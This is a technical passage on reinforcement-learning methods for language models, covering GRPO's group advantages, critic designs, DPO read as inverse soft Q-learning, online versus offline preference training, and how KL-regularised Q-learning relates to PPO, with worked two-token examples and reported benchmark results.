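A critic for a language model is usually another large language model. Lambert counts four models in PPO training: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. Removing the critic saves a lot of memory, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does so by sampling several answers to each prompt. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, set out its advantage formula:

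Â = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer receives this same number. The rest is PPO's clipped objective, with a KL penalty added to the loss instead of subtracted from the reward. If the group contains one of each answer in the two-token language, the mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.384.

| Answer | Reward | GRPO's advantage for both tokens | True advantage of the first token | True advantage of the second token |
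|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +0.91 | −0.15 | +0.5 |
| AB | 0 | −1.69 | −0.15 | −0.5 |
| BA | 0.8 | +0.39 | +0.15 | 0 |
| BB | 0.8 | +0.39 | +0.15 | 0 |

As with any completion-level advantage, the two answers that open with A push A's probability in opposite directions. Their advantages average −0.39, so GRPO favours B at first, as PPO does. In a long piece of reasoning, the model may make a mistake and then correct it. If the final answer is right, GRPO reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction.

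The group's mean reward estimates V only for the prompt. GRPO has no estimate for any later point in the answer, so it has no TD errors between tokens and does not bootstrap. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. This gives AA an advantage of 1 − 0.533 = 0.467, rather than the 0.35 from subtracting the full group's mean. Lambert shows that the two advantages differ only by a constant factor, here 4/3, so including an answer in its own baseline just makes the update smaller.

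Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives rare successes more weight. If one of eight answers is correct, it receives an advantage of +2.65 and the others receive −0.38. If four are correct, they receive +1 and the others −1. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

GRPO became well known through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025 that learned from verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. Training without a critic is now the default, and Yang and colleagues add that nearly all methods for language models assign credit based on complete answers. According to Lambert, many reasoning projects also leave out the KL penalty. Such training drops both the critic that PPO shared with Q-learning and the penalty that RLHF took from Q-learning.

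Asadulaev and colleagues argue that training without a critic still uses value information implicitly. In GRPO, backpropagation carries a signal through the model's attention layers from later tokens to earlier ones. They prove that if generation were a smooth process instead of a choice among separate tokens, this signal would on average equal the gradient of the value function with respect to the model's internal state. For real text, they bound the difference between the two, and the bound shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its next token.

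This may help explain why such a crude advantage works. But the bound is loosest where the model spreads its probability over several tokens, which is often where assigning credit correctly matters most. The signal also doesn't estimate how good a token was, since the opening A in the example still gets +0.91 or −1.69 depending on what follows it.

### Can a critic for language be reliable?

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team leave critics out of their analysis because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable value models by a general and scalable method. They report this from experience and include no experiment on it. Their algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and clips the updates.

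Their analysis does answer one objection to training without a critic, that it applies a reward for the whole answer to separate tokens. The exact correction for using slightly old data multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens, and this product varies wildly in long answers. If each ratio is 1 + δ with a small δ, the product is close to 1 plus the sum of the δs, so the token-by-token objective has almost the same gradient as the exact one. For 1,000 tokens, the approximation is good when the ratios are 1.0001 (1.1, compared with an exact product of 1.105) but poor when they are 1.001 (2, compared with 2.72).

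The method is therefore sound only if the data come from nearly the current version of the model. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, training was most stable when each batch was used for a single update. With several updates per batch, it needed clipping and a further correction specific to the model's architecture. This style of training almost entirely gives up the ability to reuse old data, which is Q-learning's main attraction. The analysis shows that one reward for a whole answer can give a valid gradient, but not that this gradient is as informative as one computed with accurate values for each token.

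Other researchers have tried to repair the critic. VC-PPO and VAPO, two methods from 2025, address its poor starting point by training it before the policy starts to change. Otherwise, the policy would learn from a reward model's scores for unfinished text. Both methods also train the critic on full returns, so that the final reward doesn't fade before it reaches the early tokens, while using a lower λ for the policy.

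Another objection to a critic is that it takes memory and computation. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it roughly doubles the amount of both needed for training. But GRPO's groups limit the number of prompts. With a budget of 64 answers, a group size of eight leaves room for only eight prompts. The paper proves that, for a fixed budget and an equally good baseline, using more answers per prompt can raise the variance of the gradient but never lower it. Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model agreed, and the effect was larger when the prompts came from several subjects.

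Their method, POISE, estimates value from signals that the language model already produces. A linear formula predicts the average reward for the prompt from the model's internal states and its uncertainty about each token. POISE samples two answers per prompt and uses the states from one to set the baseline for the other, because an answer's baseline must not depend on that answer. When the researchers used each answer's own states instead, the average score on seven mathematics tests fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

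Ordinary PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3 on the same tests, up from 25.8 before training, which is evidence that critics can work, at least for a model with 4 billion parameters. Across 17 tests in several subjects, POISE averaged 58.1, slightly higher than DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, at 56.8, and RLOO with two answers per prompt, at 56.4. POISE's baseline takes less compute, but it is still a single value per prompt, so like GRPO, POISE gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether or not that token helped.

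In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) try to assign credit to individual tokens. They argue that an ordinary critic has too little information, because to value half a solution to a mathematics problem it has to know the correct answer and predict how the policy will continue. Their critic therefore reads up to 32 other answers to the same problem, each with its reward, before it judges a given answer. Only the critic sees this extra text, so the policy doesn't need it after training.

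The critic must not be given the reward for the answer it is evaluating, because it would then predict that reward at every token and all the advantages would be zero. A critic that Manvi and colleagues trained with this information reached zero training error but was useless.

To measure the critic's accuracy, they stopped answers at various points, had the policy finish each one eight times, and compared the average reward with the critic's estimate. The extra answers lowered the error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of an answer, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 at the end. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 new answers with each method. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in AIME 2025, a competition for school students, and in MATH 500, a broader set.

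| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48 | 72.35 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.27 | 84.65 |

At λ = 0.99, the better critic made almost no difference, because the advantages came mostly from the final reward. At λ = 0, every advantage is a single TD error, V(s′) − V(s), and the policy learns only from the critic until the last token. With the ordinary critic, training at this setting lost most of its benefit, while the in-context critic gave the best results by a wide margin. This result is therefore compatible with the Qwen team's experience. A critic that is only moderately accurate is hardly worth training, since the safe, high setting of λ makes little use of it, but an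 accurate one allows the bootstrapping that value-based methods depend on.

The in-context critic had one advantage in this comparison, because it first learned from a large stored collection of answers, 32 for each problem, while GRPO used only the 1,024 new ones. Further supervised training on the correct answers in that collection raised the AIME score only to 13.02, so the stored data alone do not explain the gain. But the critic stayed fixed and valued each new answer only once, so the experiment did not test whether it could stay accurate as the policy changes over thousands of updates.

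## Direct preference optimization read as a Q-function

GRPO drops PPO's critic but still needs a source of rewards and a constant supply of new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs neither. It trains a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons, with almost the same loss used to train a reward model. The only other network it uses is the reference policy.

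### Where the normalising constant cancels

Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives a complete answer y the probability π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. For real text nobody can compute Z, which sums over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. DPO then puts the model in training, π, in place of π* and minimises

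−log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref), called the implicit reward, as the score. At the optimum, each implicit reward is the true reward minus β log Z, which is 0.760 in the two-token language with a uniform reference and β = 0.5. The implicit rewards are therefore 0.240 for AA, −0.760 for AB and 0.040 each for BA and BB. AA still beats AB by 1, so the model still predicts that people will prefer AA to AB 73 per cent of the time.

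Each comparison raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Once AA leads AB by 1, a label favouring AA has a weight of 0.27 and one favouring AB has 0.73. People favour AA in 73% of comparisons, so the updates balance and training stops there. If every label favoured AA, the gap would keep growing at any value of β.

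In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. People comparing the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. The dialogue experiments were a weaker comparison with PPO, because the only PPO model tested was a publicly available one that did no better than an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters.

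### From whole answers to tokens

This derivation treats an answer as a single action, for which the Q-value is simply the reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated it one token at a time. They start from the identity between a policy and its soft Q-values, which makes β log(π*/π_ref) equal to Q(s,a) − V(s). The next state is certain, so Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + V(s′), and

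β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When these terms are summed over an answer, the intermediate values cancel and the value at the end is zero, which leaves the total reward minus V(start). V(start) equals β log Z and cancels in the same way between two answers to the same prompt, so the loss is unchanged.

| Answer | Term for the first token | Term for the second token | Sum | Reward |
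|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −0.043 | +0.283 | 0.240 | 1 |
| AB | −0.043 | −0.717 | −0.760 | 0 |
| BA | +0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.8 |
| BB | +0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.8 |

The terms are soft advantages. The opening A has a term of −0.043 because writing it lowers the soft value from 0.760 to 0.717; no one judged the token itself to be bad. With β = 0.1 and the same preferences, the term is +0.045. If all the reward comes at the end, adding the terms so far to V(start) gives the value of unfinished text, which is 0.760 − 0.043 = 0.717 after an opening A.

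The 2024 paper counts β log π_ref(a|s) as part of each token's reward so that the model's raw scores, or logits, can be read as Q-values. As in Ψ-learning, the logits multiplied by β are then soft Q-values, but only up to a constant at each position. For example, after an opening A, logits of 2 and 0 give a second A a probability of 88 per cent, and so do logits of 12 and 10. Read as Q-values with β = 0.5, the first pair would put the value of the text "A" at 1.06 and the second would put it at 6.06.

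The argument assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to each answer's total reward, that both answers start from the same prompt, and that each action fully determines the next state. Rafailov and colleagues suggest multi-turn conversations and web-browsing agents as future uses, but the third assumption fails there unless the environment's replies are predictable. If they aren't, Q(s,a) includes the average of V(s′) over all possible replies, while the next term subtracts V(s′) for the reply that actually came. The values no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on chance in the replies.

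### Optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Because this is true of every language model, we learn little from it about any particular one. An untrained model that picks tokens uniformly is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, and a model that nearly always writes AB is optimal for a reward that favours AB. Q-learning starts from a given reward and searches for values that satisfy the Bellman equation. Here the logits are given and the reward is defined as whatever makes them satisfy that equation, so the Bellman residual is zero both before and after training. The 2024 paper therefore describes DPO as inverse Q-learning.

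The human preferences supply what the identity lacks, because DPO changes the logits until the implied reward agrees with the labels. The paper also proves that every reward that could explain the preferences has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π_ref). Equivalent rewards can divide the same total differently between tokens. For example, a reward of 0.5 for an opening A, followed by +0.5 for a second A or −0.5 for a B, gives AA and AB the same totals as before. It therefore produces the same preferences and the same best policy, so no number of comparisons between whole answers could show which version is right.

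The proof also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers, as a table can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of a policy that cannot. Three answers are worth 1, 2 and 0, and a single adjustable number θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the probability of the answer worth 1 therefore lowers that of the best answer. If nearly all the comparisons are between the answers worth 1 and 0, DPO raises θ, and the average reward falls below its starting value of 1. More labels in the same proportions do not help. A separate reward model could learn all three values from the same data, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ. Only experiments can show how much this matters for a network with billions of weights. In the paper's tests on language models, a corrected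 loss with extra variables matched held-out preferences consistently better than DPO did.

DPO also does no bootstrapping, so it avoids the deadly triad and the build-up of errors over a long answer. But without bootstrapping, it has no update that carries a known reward back to earlier text. A later section covers methods that do this by fitting a model's logits to a Bellman equation for a given reward.

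### Which tokens get the credit

The 2024 paper tested whether a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons of whole Reddit summaries could assign credit to individual tokens. One post concerned an offer of 38k for an entry-level job. The researchers altered its summary to say 250k and "management position", and the implicit rewards changed mainly at those two errors. Two other altered summaries gave similar results. The examples were few and hand-picked, and the researchers did not check the implied values by completing unfinished answers, as Manvi and colleagues later did for their critic.

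The labels alone often don't determine how credit is divided among the tokens. Suppose a dataset compares only the two-token answers AA and BA, and AA wins 55 per cent of the time. A model that opens with A 60 per cent of the time and then picks at random fits these labels, and puts all the credit on the first token. A model that opens at random, then writes A 60 per cent of the time after A and 40 per cent of the time after B, fits them equally well, but puts all the credit on the last token. Comparing all four possible answers would leave only one solution. Real datasets usually have one pair of answers per prompt, so the division of credit depends on what the network has learned from other prompts. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) likewise concludes that the token-level optimum is hard to reach from labels on whole answers.

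The network can generalise badly. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematics example in which DPO's implicit rewards were high for line breaks but not for the key numbers. The paper proposes Q-RM, which trains a separate network on the preferences and uses its logits as token-level Q-values, so a token's score doesn't also have to determine its probability of being written. PPO with Q-RM achieved accuracy on mathematics problems 5.85 percentage points higher than PPO with a reward model that scores whole answers. Q-RM's derivation assumes that the best policy puts almost all its probability on one token at each step. This would be a poor approximation for the opening of the two-token language, where the soft policy is split 46 to 54.

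Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace part of the problem to wording. Possible answers share a fixed total probability, so making one phrasing more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely. They trained implicit and ordinary reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on the original phrasings, but on paraphrases the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time, while the ordinary models remained perfect. With a standard preference dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were again less reliable than ordinary ones on paraphrases and translations, but did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

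Other researchers have changed DPO to direct credit to particular tokens. *TGDPO* (2025) builds token-level rewards from an existing model into the loss. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, instead vary β from token to token, letting the model move further from the reference where the model's implicit reward is large and the reference is confident. They update these β values throughout training because the important tokens keep changing. In one run, only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end. They take this as a sign that misplaced credit like that on line breaks is partly a feature of early training.

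On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Se-DPO won 50.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, compared with 42.5 per cent for TGDPO and 40.8 per cent for DPO. On MT-Bench, another test, it scored 6.9, below DPO's 8.2 and even the untuned model's 7.9. Varying β also breaks the derivation, because the intermediate values no longer cancel once the two answers diverge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is an approximation.

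### Searching with the model's own probabilities

If the logits are Q-values, looking for a probable answer should amount to looking for a good one. The 2024 paper shows this with the same cancellation. A partial answer's score is its reward so far, with β log π_ref included, plus the value of what follows. The partial answer with the highest score is also the most probable one under the optimal policy. Beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once, therefore needs no separate value function. In the two-token language, always taking the likelier token means opening with B and reaching an answer with a reward of 0.8. A beam of two keeps both openings and finds AA, which has a probability of 40 per cent.

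Beam search with five beams raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15 per cent on 256 Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging its summaries against the dataset's. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of the implicit reward, whose quality is limited by the preferences and by how well the network generalises from them.

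### Why the chosen answers become less likely

During DPO training, the chosen and rejected answers often both become less probable. The 2024 paper derives part of this effect from the objective. The average of β log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's own answers is minus β times a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. In the example, the average is (0.240 − 0.760 + 0.040 + 0.040)/4 = −0.11. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO. Its own output then resembles those answers, so their log-probability has to fall on average during DPO.

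In the example, probability moves from AB to better answers, but nothing in the loss function ensures this. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one.

DPO has a related weakness with answers missing from the file, which receive no preference signal according to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). For the file that compares only AA with BA, a model that writes AA 6 per cent of the time, BA 4 per cent, BB 10 per cent and AB 80 per cent fits the labels as well as the two models above, although AB is the worst answer. PPO would generate AB and subtract a KL penalty of about 0.58 each time. DPO computes the ratio to the reference only for answers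 in the file, so its loss never includes this penalty.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trains a model to write audio settings in a strict format. The model broke the format with offline DPO at a small β, but followed it every time with GRPO, even with β at zero, because GRPO penalised each broken answer as soon as the model generated it.

### Fixed files and fresh answers

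DPO's loss can be used with new answers as well as a fixed dataset. The current model writes several answers, a reward model or a checker ranks them, and the loss is applied to the best and worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used this to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a checker and, in separate runs, on users' requests with a reward model. Even the offline pairs came from the same model, before this training. The table gives the percentage of Math500 problems solved and the scores on two tests of instruction-following, judged by GPT-4o.

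| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, generating model renewed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO perform about equally well, while offline DPO performs much worse, so most of the gap comes from training on answers from an older version of the model rather than from the loss. Updating the model that generates the answers every 10 training updates closes much of the gap. However, online DPO loses the original method's main advantages, because it again needs a source of rewards and a loop that generates and scores answers.

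It is not obvious why fresh answers from the model help, because they carry no new information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that offline DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Their preferred explanation for the benefit is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple judgement from the data, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple judgements.

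Razin and colleagues provide evidence against one version of this idea, which holds that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the model must also learn to write the good answers. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model picked the correct route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, against 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model, but never wrote a correct route itself. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to ten in a billion gives it an implicit reward of 1.15 at β = 0.5, yet the model will still practically never write it. Accurate implicit rewards for whole answers therefore do not guarantee a good policy, unlike a table of correct Q-values.

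*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) instead attributes the benefit of on-policy training to coverage, because an improving model supplies comparisons between responses like those it now produces. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) found in controlled experiments that much of the advantage of repeated rounds of DPO came from the separate preference model used to label the comparisons. An offline method that learned from such a model matched iterative DPO in about 42 per cent less training time.

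Training on fresh answers can also give worse results. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the starting model and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. Both used the same external reward model. *CroCo* attributes this to online training repeatedly optimising against live scores, which amplified the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the reward model only once, to label the training data. Developers still try both methods. The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, compares offline DPO, online DPO and several ways of combining them.

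## KL-regularised Q-learning tested against PPO

The logits of a model trained with DPO are Q-values only in the sense that there is some reward for which they are the Q-values. Q-learning and policy-gradient methods would be more closely linked if their updates changed the same weights in the same direction. Schulman and colleagues looked for such a link in 2017 because deep Q-learning agents often played well even though their Q-values were very inaccurate. They suggested that this could partly be because Q-learning implicitly performs policy-gradient updates.

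### One gradient derived two ways

The derivation is shortest if a whole answer y counts as one action. Build its Q-value from the policy and a learned value V for the prompt, using the identity that came with the soft Bellman equation:

Q(y) = V + β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Q-learning here means reducing the squared error ½(Q(y) − r(y))². Write r̃(y) for the reward after the KL penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Then Q(y) − r(y) equals V − r̃(y), and the gradient of the squared error for one answer is

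−β (r̃(y) − V) ∇log π(y) + (V − r̃(y)) ∇V

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the first term gives β times a REINFORCE update on the penalised reward, with V as the baseline. The second term moves V towards the penalised reward, as in training a critic. When the answers come from the current policy, the first term averages to exactly β times the policy gradient.

In the two-token language with β = 0.5, a uniform policy and a uniform reference, the policy gradient for the score of the answer AA is 0.0875, and the squared-error update raises that score by half as much, 0.044. V does not affect this average, as with any baseline. Now suppose the answers come from a file in which 70 per cent are AA and the other three have 10 per cent each. If V is much too high, say 2, AA's reward is below its Q-value, and because AA dominates the data, the update lowers its score by 0.21.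 The update no longer follows the policy gradient, but Q-learning still ends in the right place, because V falls as well and the error reaches zero only when every Q-value equals its reward.

For answers of several tokens, Schulman and colleagues use n-step targets, and the same substitution gives a sum of TD errors, which is the advantage estimate of an actor-critic method. The result holds only if the policy is soft-optimal for the current Q-function, which the formula for Q guarantees, and the data comes from that policy. Each gradient step changes the policy, so new data must be collected after every step. The result also fixes the weight of the value error at 1/β relative to the policy gradient.

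Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence*, use the convexity of entropy to derive a related result, that soft Q-learning and the penalised policy gradient have the same optimum. Their proof is rigorous for a single action, but they describe it as heuristic in general. Sharing an optimum is a much weaker property than sharing an update, since two algorithms could reach the same policy through different updates.

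### The Atari check

Two update rules with the same average gradient could still perform differently if one gradient estimate were noisier. In the Atari comparison mentioned earlier, Schulman and colleagues therefore took A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, and replaced only its update rule with a Q-learning one. The two versions matched closely in most games, over three runs each, and the Q-learning version was stable without a target network or an epsilon-greedy schedule.

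With the usual β of 0.01, the theory gives the value error a weight of 100, while A2C normally uses 0.5. A weight of 100 made both algorithms unstable, so the experimenters rescaled the two parts of the Q-learning gradient to match A2C's settings. The tested algorithm therefore no longer minimised a plain squared error. The result shows that the two gradient estimates are about equally usable, but plain soft Q-learning with the weight of 100 did not train stably.

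A separate test changed one line of DQN, replacing the hard maximum with a soft one. With only two runs per game, a version with an entropy bonus did slightly better than ordinary DQN, and a version with a KL penalty against random play did worse. The entropy version differs from the KL version only by an added constant reward per step, which encourages longer episodes, so the gain may have come from the constant rather than from the soft maximum. In language-model training, a constant reward per token would favour longer answers.

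### A language model trained as a Q-function

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to RLHF in a method called KLQ. KLQ uses the same formula for Q at each token, where π is the language model and V is a value head, a small extra output added to the same network. Training minimises only the squared error between Q and a target. The loss has no separate policy term, but Q is computed from π, so raising one token's Q-value relative to the others makes that token more probable.

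This form lets Q-learning start from a language model instead of a Q-network with random weights, which would write gibberish. In KLQ, as in Ψ-learning, the policy starts as the reference, so every log-ratio is initially zero and all tokens at a given point have the same Q-value. *ShiQ* (2025), another soft Q-learning loss for language models, also uses the reference policy to get a better start.

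The formula also removes the need to compute the soft maximum separately, because the value head's output already equals it. That output also equals the current policy's average Q-value minus its KL penalty, so soft Q-learning and evaluation of the current policy have the same target here, though their targets differ in soft actor-critic.

KLQ's TD error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

A one-step target would use only this error. That suits a game with frequent points, but in RLHF the reward model's score arrives with the last token. Until the score has propagated back, the target for each earlier token is only the value head's output for the next position, and the value head starts with random weights. Brown and colleagues therefore use λ-returns, as PQN does. If all estimates are zero and a 24-token answer earns 1, a λ of 0.95 immediately gives the first token a target of 0.31, whereas the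 one-step table needed 24 visits to give it any value.

If KLQ could fit its targets exactly, it would solve the two-token language in two rounds with β = 0.5 and λ = 1. Under the uniform policy, an opening A is worth 0.5 and an opening B 0.8, so the first round lowers the probability of opening with A to 35 per cent. It also raises the probability of following A with another A to 88 per cent. An opening A is then worth 0.717, so the second round raises its probability to 46 per cent, the soft optimum. The policy gradient also first lowered the probability of an opening A and later raised it.

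With real text, a network seldom trains on the same partial answer twice, so it usually gets only one token and one target for each state. If that target is higher than predicted, the network can fit it by raising V, which leaves the policy unchanged, or by raising the token's log-ratio. Schulman and colleagues noticed that in their version, a value function that is free to change absorbs part of the measured advantage, so the policy changes less.

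### The modified PPO that matches KLQ

Brown and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 compares whole rounds of training instead of single gradient steps. It allows cautious targets, which move only a fraction α of the way from the old Q-value to the λ-return. Let π_k be the policy that wrote the current batch and Â its estimated advantages. If each round fits its targets exactly, the next policy is the one that maximises

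E[ (π/π_k) Â ] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − η KL(π‖π_k), with η = β(1 − α)/α

The value function is also the one a squared-error fit would give. The proof follows from the exponential form of the policy. Mixing old and new Q-values in proportions 1 − α and α multiplies the corresponding policies, raised to the powers 1 − α and α, and a penalty for leaving π_k would select the same product. After an opening A in the example, with β = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the mixed Q-values are 0.5 and 0, which give a second A a probability of 73 per cent. The objective gives the same probability, since η is also 0.5. With α = 1, the probability is 88 per cent.

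Schulman and colleagues had proved a precursor to this result, showing that a damped Q-learning step corresponds to a natural policy gradient step. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its weights. Their proof assumes that the value function stays fixed.

The objective resembles a variant of PPO that penalises movement away from the old policy instead of clipping, but with the last KL term reversed. PPO's variant uses KL(π_k‖π), which becomes very large when the new policy almost stops doing something the old one often did. If two tokens were equally likely under the old policy and the new one gives one of them 99.9 per cent, PPO's divergence is 2.76 and KLQ's is 0.69. KLQ's divergence can't exceed log 2 in this case, however certain the new policy becomes, so KLQ penalises a policy much less for dropping options.

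The experiments did not use even that penalty for leaving the old policy, because Brown and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, which makes η zero. The PPO that matches the tested algorithm therefore has only the KL penalty towards the reference, with a β of 0.05, and no clipping. At that setting, an exact fit to the rewards of AA and AB would raise the probability of the second A from 50 per cent to practically 100 per cent in one round, whereas PPO's clipping removes the incentive to go beyond 60 per cent. KLQ did not move that far because it took only four gradient steps per batch.

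### Summaries and dialogue

Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with ordinary clipped PPO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing the last reply in a conversation with an assistant. Both algorithms started from versions of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, that others had already tuned for each task. Each run generated 75,000 answers in batches of 192, made fewer than 1,600 updates, and took around five hours on four GPUs.

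KLQ and PPO ended with similar rewards, though KLQ was sometimes slightly behind during training on dialogue. Across a range of penalty weights, they reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, and Brown and colleagues attributed most of the differences to noise. Training times differed by at most two minutes. A λ of 0.95 was close to the best setting for KLQ, although it sometimes learned faster at first with higher values.

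Some of this agreement follows from the algebra. Substituting KLQ's formula for Q into its TD error gives r − β log(π/π_ref) + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error that PPO computes when it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Given the same batch and value head, the two algorithms compute identical advantage estimates before the PPO code normalises its own. The first KLQ step on a batch therefore pushes the policy in the direction of PPO's unnormalised advantages. That step gives the value error a weight of 20 relative to the policy gradient.

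More surprisingly, when GPT-4o mini compared the finished models' answers, it preferred KLQ's on both tasks at every penalty weight, most clearly for summaries at the higher weights. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ's better-founded treatment of the KL penalty may be the reason. This is possible, since PPO computes the penalty when it generates a batch and then holds it fixed, while KLQ recomputes the log-ratio at every step. However, no experiment isolated this difference.

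The preference itself is uncertain. The judge compared responses to 32 prompts per task, each in both orders, giving 64 judgements for each penalty weight. Even if the algorithms were equally good and the judgements independent, KLQ's share would fall outside 42 to 58 per cent one time in five. Two orderings of the same pair are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Brown and colleagues describe their intervals as wide, even though they are 80 per cent intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent ones. The consistency across weights is stronger evidence, because each weight involved a separately trained pair of models, but all the comparisons on a task used the same 32 prompts. There were also few repeated runs to show how much a result changes by chance.

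Both algorithms used settings that others had tuned for PPO, so KLQ might improve with its own. The similar rewards are therefore good evidence that a small model can be trained on a reward model by fitting Q-values, with no policy-gradient loss, but weaker evidence that doing so has any benefit. Like PPO, KLQ discards its data after each batch, so it does not use Q-learning's ability to learn from old answers. Brown and colleagues leave that for future work, reasoning that generating new text is not usually the limiting factor.

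### Several steps, clipping and no KL term

The equality of gradients holds only for the first step on a batch. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) notes that PPO clips nothing at the first step, because the policy has not yet moved, and that later steps on the same batch are biased. Those biased steps can still speed up learning when the policy is far from its goal. From the second step on, KLQ's updates shrink as Q approaches its target, while PPO's advantage estimates stay fixed and its updates continue until clipping removes the gradient.

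Proposition 4.1 doesn't apply to the ordinary PPO that KLQ was tested against, even though clipping can be written as a KL penalty, because KLQ corresponds to one constant penalty coefficient for all samples. *KLip-PPO* (2026) proves that the clipped objective has the same gradient as one with a separate coefficient for each sample. That coefficient is zero unless clipping has removed the sample's gradient, in which case it exactly cancels the sample's advantage.

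The placement of the KL term also matters when each batch is used for several updates. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with four updates per batch was stable when the log-ratio was part of the reward, as in PPO for RLHF, but unstable when it was part of the loss.

Without a KL or entropy term, soft Q-learning becomes ordinary Q-learning, and its equivalence to policy gradients no longer holds. The policy always takes the highest-valued action, and a small change in the weights almost never changes which action that is, so there is no policy gradient to match. The equivalence therefore has little bearing on the many reasoning models that developers train without a KL penalty.

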